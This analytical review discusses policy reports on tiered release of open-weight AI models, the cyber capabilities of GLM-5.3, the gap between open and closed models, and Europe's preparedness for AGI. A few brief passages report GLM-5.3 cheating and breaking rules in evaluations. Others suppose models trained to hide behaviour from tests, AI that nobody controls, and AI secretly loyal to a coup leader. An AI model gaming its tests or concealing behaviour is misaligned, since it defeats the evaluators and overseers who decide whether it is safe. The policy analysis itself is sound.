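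They also want institutions to prepare for misuse. Companies that make DNA to order should screen requests more rigorously, power grids and nuclear plants should meet higher cybersecurity standards, and national agencies should collect reports of AI incidents for early warning. One precedent is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose Scientific Advisory Board regularly assesses how new technology affects the chemical weapons treaty. Such preparation works against misuse of models from any country, whether or not the developer cooperates, an advantage they underplay.

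The main proposal is tiered release, with stricter conditions for more capable models. Most models would be open to download, riskier ones would have restricted access, and a model that no arrangement makes safe would not be released. The tiers are not numbered, and the thresholds between them are not quantified.

A hypothetical model called Kestrel writes good software and is also skilled at finding security flaws. Its developer would first test it against specific threats, using methods and risk thresholds that government AI safety institutes had developed. The developer might present the results as a safety case, which states exactly what is safe about the model and gives the evidence for each claim. If Kestrel stayed below the thresholds, anyone could download it. Özcan had already worked on risk thresholds at CFG.

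If Kestrel crossed the threshold for cyberattacks but was still valuable to science, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, much as UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data. Other people could use it in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they could experiment without having the weights. If even these arrangements were too risky, the developer would have to withhold Kestrel. Better safeguards might later allow the developer to move it to a more open tier. But the developer couldn't restrict access again once the weights were public, so a decision to release them could not be reversed if it proved too lenient.

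The verified tier is weaker than the comparison with medical data suggests, because one leak would move Kestrel to the open tier permanently. If 200 laboratories held the weights and each had an independent 1% chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. The figures are invented, but they show why a tier for dangerous models would have to be very small or rely on sandboxes. Some safety research, however, needs direct access to the weights, which sandboxes don't allow.

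Restricted access also concentrates power. Someone has to decide who counts as a legitimate researcher, and the developer keeps full use of a model that others can only apply for. Mishcon de Reya, a British law firm, made a similar objection to Anthropic's views on open models, arguing that restrictions may favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers. *Beyond the Binary* accepts that some models may become too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them. It argues that this may be the safest course, especially if governments and experts from many countries agree on it, and that developers can meanwhile help people use existing open models.

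This doesn't fully answer the objection. International agreement would make the restriction more legitimate, but the companies with the strongest models would still be the only ones to have them. In the Silicon Blackmail ending, which Özcan helped write, American companies use that kind of advantage to make the EU weaken a law. The report spends about a paragraph on this problem, which is too little.

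### What the tests can miss

Tiers work only if someone can measure risk well enough to place a model in the right one. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai launched in August 2026, shows how hard this can be. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model scored 84.5% in Z.ai's own evaluation on a benchmark for finding software flaws, slightly ahead of Anthropic's closed Claude Mythos 5. On another benchmark, for exploiting flaws in hardened software, it scored 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. A regulator would place GLM-5.3 at the frontier or well behind it depending on which benchmark they used.

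Outside tests are inconclusive. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). This was Irregular's best result for an open model, but it fell short of the leading models. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model broke the rules in some of Irregular's other tests, which makes its correct answers harder to interpret. AISI thinks its method slightly underestimates open models because it made no special effort to maximize their performance. But its simulated networks have no active defenders, so success there may overstate what a model could do against a well-protected company.

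A model can also become more dangerous after its release, which is a harder problem. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 entirely by training GLM-5.2 further, and the score on the exploitation benchmark rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Few groups could match that training, but any that could were free to start from GLM-5.2's weights, which were already public. Testing GLM-5.2 on its release day would therefore have given only a lower bound on what it could do. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss was better in this respect because it included deliberate retraining.

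The authors acknowledge that the capabilities of open models are poorly measured. They say the most immediate priority is to find out what these models can do in specific threat scenarios, and they want safety institutes to work with biologists, chemists and intelligence agencies. They compare two reports on AI and biological weapons to show how much the findings depend on which systems are studied. The US National Academies looked mainly at specialised biological design tools, and the RAND Corporation at general language models. Both found that current systems still required considerable expertise, but RAND was much more alarmed about how quickly that was changing.

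The report doesn't explain what developers should do until the tests improve. Its rule that a release needs credible evidence of safety implies waiting. Applied strictly to the most capable models, whose safeguards the report describes as unreliable, the rule would come close to the ban that Özcan and Reddel proposed in 2024. If developers may release whenever the tests find nothing alarming, the tiers will restrict very little. The report leans toward waiting, but a developer could read it either way.

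### How far behind open models are

In their Transformer article, Özcan and colleagues wrote that the best open-weight models performed about 15% worse than closed ones and that the gap might keep shrinking. In August 2026, the open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 60 on one index of useful work and the closed Claude Opus 5 scored 63, a gap of about 5%. But the percentage depends heavily on the choice of test, and researchers now usually express the gap in months.

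The gap between open and closed models hasn't clearly shrunk when measured in months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. For cyber skills, Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026. AISI found four to seven months that July, down from six to ten for most of 2025. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 roughly equal overall to a closed OpenAI model released six months earlier. All of these estimates may be too low, since *How far behind are open models?* found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost half compared with private ones.

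Even a steady lag is bad for defenders when the frontier moves quickly. Dangerous abilities become available to everyone, in open-weight models whose safeguards can be removed, about half a year after they first appear in a closed model. The gap's main benefit is that it gives banks, hospitals and software companies those months to fix the flaws that closed models find.

### Chinese models and the American debate

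If America or Europe (which already depends on foreign AI) adopted tiers alone, the rules would not bind developers elsewhere. Hedlin (2026) noted in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open models are now Chinese. Users could download one of those instead, and development might shift to where the rules are loosest. The investor David Sacks made this point about AI regulation in general, saying that testing and approval would handicap the United States because China "will not adopt the same constraints" (Fortune, 2026).

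Because open models can run anywhere, the authors want the safety institutes of different countries to agree on common tests and standards. They have no real answer for a country that refuses. Sacks's prediction is too confident, however. Z.ai, a Chinese company, held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks while vetted security partners tested it, a modest form of staged release. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) still concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model came out without meaningful safeguards. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and so has an interest in the question, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

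American politics has gone in a different direction from the report. In July 2026 Kimi K3, another Chinese open model, came close to the best American ones, and officials reportedly considered banning American companies from using such models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of others signed a letter against restrictions. Anthropic didn't sign, but in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) Amodei denied ever wanting a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, which is close to what Özcan and her co-authors think.

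On 20 November the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into Chinese open models. The committees had examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The chairmen found that American companies choose these models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, and that the United States has no competitive open alternative. They also accused Chinese developers of copying abilities from American models, and Beijing of using low prices to make other countries dependent. Their 12 recommendations include an American open-weight programme and a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

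The worry about dependence is reasonable. A company that has downloaded a model can keep running that version whatever Beijing decides, but China could withhold the next version or charge for it. The chairmen are also right that a model's origin can matter if its developer has trained it to behave in ways that ordinary tests don't detect.

But these recommendations sort models by country of origin, while *Beyond the Binary* would sort them by capability. The difference matters most for misuse. An American open model as capable as GLM-5.3 would be just as useful to a criminal, yet the White House framework would exempt it from testing. Barring Chinese models from federal contracts wouldn't stop criminals from using them either, because the bar would apply only to contractors.

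## Preparing Europe for AGI

*Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, published on 16 December 2025 by CFG and RAND Europe, the European arm of the American research organisation RAND, is about Europe's dependence on other countries to make AI models. While that dependence lasts, European governments can set few conditions on the models. Özcan is fifth of the report's eleven authors. Maximilian Negele of RAND and Daan Juijn of CFG contributed equally and are the corresponding authors. The report doesn't credit chapters to individuals, and Negele and colleagues state only that they agree on the core argument and may differ on specific claims.

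Özcan and co-authors argue that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040 or earlier, that it could disrupt economic growth, military power and international stability, and that Europe isn't ready. They reviewed about 300 English-language sources between July and November 2025, prioritising work that directly addressed AGI timelines, its geopolitical effects or Europe's preparedness. This selection probably favours writers who already take AGI seriously, since sceptics often write about AI without mentioning AGI.

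### When AGI might arrive

The authors began with existing forecasts. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave machines of roughly this ability a 25% chance of arriving by the early 2030s and 50% by the 2040s. In 2020, the median estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus put AGI about 50 years away, but by late 2024 it had moved to 2031. A 2023 review by Epoch AI covered forecasts of "transformative" AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. Forecasts based on human judgement put its chance of arriving at about 25% by 2030 and 57% by 2050, while quantitative models put it at 8% and 27%.

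These figures don't single out the 2030s. The judgement-based ones give a 32% probability (57 − 25) for 2030 to 2050, so the probability for the 2030s alone is at most about a third. The maximum from the models is even lower. Negele and colleagues give no probability for their window and call it plausible rather than likely. They also note that Epoch AI's review predates the progress made since 2023.

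They then asked whether a shortage of data, computing power or new algorithms would stop progress first. By late 2024 developers were already training on most of the good text on the internet. Since then they have relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and learns from the attempts that a checker accepts. This generates new training data, but works best where software can check the answer, as in coding. Electricity is another constraint, as AI data centres could need 68 gigawatts worldwide by 2027, slightly more than Poland's total capacity. The authors concluded that power and money might slow developers but were unlikely to halt them before 2030.

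For algorithms, they relied partly on METR, which measures the length of the software tasks AI agents can complete, based on how long each task would take a person. That length had doubled about every seven months. If the trend held, by 2031 agents would complete half of the software tasks that take a person a month.

The lack of an obvious bottleneck suggests that developers can keep improving their systems with known methods, but those methods may not lead to AGI. The paper acknowledges this and cites the International AI Safety Report's warning that AGI may need several new paradigms.

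A later survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), gives more distant dates. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually accurate forecasting record) said 2047. Superforecasters put the chance of it happening this century at about 80%, so their overall chance of it happening by 2047 is roughly half of that, or 40%.

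The institute's milestone is much stricter than the report's working definition. An AI that outperformed people at 80% of office work would count as AGI for Negele and colleagues, but it would not meet the institute's milestone if the top 10% of barristers still outperformed it. The two sets of dates are therefore compatible.

The survey also asked about METR's measure, which allows a closer comparison. At the time, AI could manage 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success. The median superforecaster expected this to rise to eight hours by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. Growth from 1.5 to eight hours takes about 2.4 doublings, which at the old rate would take 17 months, until late 2027, so the experts evidently expected the trend to slow.

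*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who worked on *AI 2027*, moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. The report's window is a reasonable assumption for planning, but forecasters do not all agree on it.

### What AGI could change

Human labour limits how fast an economy can grow. If machines could do the same work more cheaply, that limit would disappear, and countries with AGI might outgrow those without it. The countries with AGI could also decide who else could use their systems and on what terms. The paper describes a possible world of AGI-makers and AGI-takers, in which Europe would be among the takers.

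Economists disagree about how much AI will increase GDP. Daron Acemoglu of MIT expects it to add between 1.1% and 1.6% in total over ten years, while others predict growth of well over 10% a year. At 10% a year, an economy would be about 2.6 times as large after a decade. Much of the disagreement is about whether companies and institutions will adopt AI as slowly as they adopted earlier technologies.

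The military argument is that AGI would make large numbers of autonomous weapons and decoys easier to deploy, and might invent new weapons faster than rivals could respond. Some writers compare this with the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with better technology quickly overwhelmed Iraq's army, the fourth largest in the world. Critics reply that Iraq's army also had poor training, command and morale. Negele and colleagues note that decisive weapons have been rare, and conclude that neither explosive growth nor a military upheaval is inevitable.

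Fear of such shifts could be dangerous even if the shifts never happened. A government that expects a rival's AGI to leave it helpless has a reason to act first, by cutting corners on safety, blocking chip sales or attacking data centres. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think mutual threats of sabotage could keep the peace, much as nuclear deterrence has. Critics answer that disabling a rival's AI project would be very hard, and that states might accept being vulnerable only after near-catastrophes.

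Power could also pass to terrorists, to AI systems that nobody controls, or to a few people who own the systems. For example, a leader could stage a coup with the help of AI systems secretly loyal to them. Making AI do what its controllers want would not prevent such a coup, so the authors call for stronger democratic checks as well as alignment research.

### Europe's position

The table gives the main comparisons from Negele and colleagues.

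| Measure | Europe | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI computing capacity | About 5% (EU) | US about 75%, China 14% |
| Best models | 6 to 12 months behind | American and Chinese leaders |
| Notable models produced in 2024 | 3, excluding Google DeepMind | US 40, China 15 |
| Initial funding of the main AI body | EU AI Office, €46 million | UK AI Security Institute, £100 million (about €113 million) |
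| Share of AI start-up funding, first half of 2024 | About 6% (EU) | The rest of a world total above $35 billion |
| Share of top AI researchers by workplace, 2022 | 8% in continental Europe | More than half in the US, 12% in China, 8% in the UK |

The computing figure is imprecise because it comes from a dataset that covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputers and counts government machines more fully than private ones. Europe's true share may be even lower, since public supercomputers are an important part of its capacity.

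The lag in models depends largely on one French company, Mistral. Its Magistral Medium scored 75.3% on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 88% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The commercial gap was far wider. By June 2025, OpenAI's revenue was running at $10 billion a year, while Mistral expected $60 million for all of 2025.

The budgets of the EU AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute aren't directly comparable because the two bodies do different jobs. The Office enforces a law and can demand information from developers. The Institute studies risks for the British government, can work on national security and has more freedom over pay. Britain pledged it a further £240 million in 2025. The authors are mainly concerned that nobody in the EU has the staff or mandate to keep governments informed about the most advanced AI. They regard this as one of the easier problems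 to fix, because Europe has the experts and needs the political will to hire them.

In 2023, European industry paid 158% more for electricity than American industry, and approval for a new data centre took about 48 months on average. The EU's planned "gigafactories" would hold around 500,000 advanced chips in total, while OpenAI alone expected to have more than a million by the end of 2025. The EU's €200 billion investment plan for AI included only about €7 billion of new public money.

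Europe has two sources of leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and the EU's single market accounts for about 17% of world GDP. But ASML relies on American technology, so the US government can also restrict its exports, and Europe depends on the United States for security and cloud services. Using ASML against China would invite retaliation and speed up Chinese efforts to replace it.

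Europe is closer to the United States in using AI than in building it. In one McKinsey survey, 80% of European respondents and 82% of North American ones said their organisations used AI, although data from Anthropic show a clearer American lead. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding found that spreading a general-purpose technology through the economy can matter more than inventing it. If that holds for AI, Europe can tolerate being a year behind in models as long as it can still buy the best ones, so the case for alarm depends heavily on whether that access is secure.

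### The proposed Preparedness Report

Negele and colleagues mainly want the President of the European Commission to request an AGI Preparedness Report, ideally finished within six months and presented to the EU's heads of government at a dedicated event. It would be modelled on the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank. The lead author would need the highest political standing and strong technical credibility, a small expert team, and freedom to reach unwelcome conclusions.

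The mandate covers Europe's economic gains and sovereignty, the preparation of its institutions and societies, and international stability. Within it the authors list about thirty sets of questions and some policy options:

- **Awareness:** The EU AI Office could gain a unit that tracks advanced AI for policymakers, and more member states could set up AI security institutes. Governments could also agree in advance what would trigger emergency decisions, such as AI that works unaided on month-long tasks.
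- **The AI value chain:** Europe could insist on full control of military and critical systems, and buy foreign AI for less sensitive uses. It could build its own frontier models, or share the cost with countries such as Britain, Canada and Japan, and use ASML to bargain for chips.
- **International stability:** Europe could develop technology for verifying agreements between the United States and China. It would also have to decide what it wanted, which could be anything from a global pause to a single international AGI project.

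The authors give good reasons for studying these options before choosing among them. Hundreds of billions of euros spent on data centres could be wasted if the technology changed, and decisions about energy, defence, taxation and trade affect one another. A six-month study is also cheap enough to be worthwhile even if AGI by 2040 is unlikely, but the investments it might recommend would need much stronger evidence.

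Draghi's report is a less encouraging precedent on speed. A year after its publication, the EU had fully implemented 43 of its 383 recommendations, or 11.2%. The authors accept this figure but reply that the report changed how European institutions discuss competitiveness. *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, supports them by presenting the Commission's technology package of June 2026 as an answer to Draghi. But that package came 21 months after his report and consisted of proposals. If the Commission had ordered the AGI report in December 2025, the same delay would have put the resulting proposals in early 2028. Laws that took as long as the AI Act would then arrive around 2031, within the period when the authors think AGI could appear.

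The team would also be hard to assemble. The authors want it to include specialists now working at frontier AI companies, on several times normal EU pay, while protecting the lead author from industry pressure. CFG's scenario project had excluded industry employees to avoid that conflict. The specialists' knowledge may justify including them, but the proposal has no rule for handling their commercial interests.

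The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) set out twenty policy options in *AI Preparedness*, which drew on the joint report, without waiting for the Commission. One is a "CERN for AI", a jointly governed laboratory with enough computing power to train frontier models. CFG warned against choosing only some of the options, because many depend on one another.

Özcan helped to present the findings in a webinar on 21 January 2026. RAND published the recording, *Is Europe Prepared for AGI?* (Shamir, Negele and colleagues, 2026), on 6 February and lists her as one of four contributors, with Afek Shamir, Negele and Ben Horton. They discuss how AGI could change the balance of power and what European policymakers should do. The event notice from RAND Europe (2026) summarises the joint report and doesn't attribute any separate opinions to her. The only transcript is an unedited automatic one on YouTube,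 so the video is the best source for her own words.

### The Commission's technology package

The European Commission presented its European Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June 2026. According to the Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026), the package consists of two proposed laws, the Chips Act 2.0 and the Cloud and AI Development Act, along with an open-source strategy and a roadmap for AI and digital technology in energy. The package does not include an AGI Preparedness Report, though the Commission could still order one separately.

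The package addresses several weaknesses that Negele and colleagues identified. The Chips Act 2.0 would limit permitting to 12 months (Jones Day, *EU Proposes Tech Sovereignty Package with Major Implications for Digital Markets*, 2026). The cloud law is meant to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years. It would also create four levels of sovereignty for public-sector cloud and AI services, with stricter requirements for more sensitive uses. These levels begin to answer the report's question about which systems Europe must control.

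The funding is less certain. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) lists €120 billion more for semiconductors, €200 billion for data centres by 2036 and €100 billion for cloud, AI and gigafactories, but notes that these are mostly targets for attracting investment. In Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* (2026), Juijn called the data centre plans "too little, too late" and said the largest American cloud companies were spending €200 billion on AI data centres in a single quarter.

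### A more drastic answer

Eight days after the Commission's announcement, Juijn, Negele, Alex Petropoulos and others published *Europe 2031* (2026) in a personal capacity. It is an 18,000-word story about a Commission official who cannot persuade her superiors to take AI seriously. By March 2031 in the story, Europe has almost lost the ability to choose its own future. The United States rations Europe's access to computing power, and American AI companies buy European car factories to build robots.

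The December report's corresponding authors both helped write *Europe 2031*, but the story takes a different position. The report treated AGI as plausible and called for a study, whereas *Europe 2031* presents an AI transformation as large as the industrial revolution, arriving within years, and calls for action now. The report left open whether Europe should build frontier models. Juijn now thinks Europe should assume it has lost the race in large language models and invest in energy, chips, data centres and robotics. He would let American cloud companies build many of the data centres in return for guarantees of access and sovereignty.

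The two works also disagree about the value of Europe's market. In December the authors argued that rising training costs would make American companies need foreign customers, which would give the EU bargaining power. Juijn now expects computing power to become so scarce that those companies will have little reason to keep serving Europe. Which view is right depends on whether the companies run short of customers or chips first. If they run short of chips first, the EU will struggle to enforce its AI rules.

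In *Europe 2031*, a response to the scenario, Weiler (2026) objects that the case for building data centres depends on assumptions the scenario doesn't state. Readers can't easily tell which of these would have to be false for the advice to be wrong. The December report is less vivid but makes this easier to judge, because it sets out the evidence for each step and the main objections.

Events soon gave the warning some support. Within days of publication, the American government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its most advanced models, a step the story had placed in 2029, according to Tech Policy Press' *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?* (2026). Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) dates the order to 12 June and the models' return to 1 July.

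The interruption lasted less than three weeks, but it showed that Europe's access to the best models can end without warning. It also exposed a gap in the proposed remedy, because an American company's guarantee offers little protection if Washington can override it, and a data centre in Europe is useful only if it has a good model to run.
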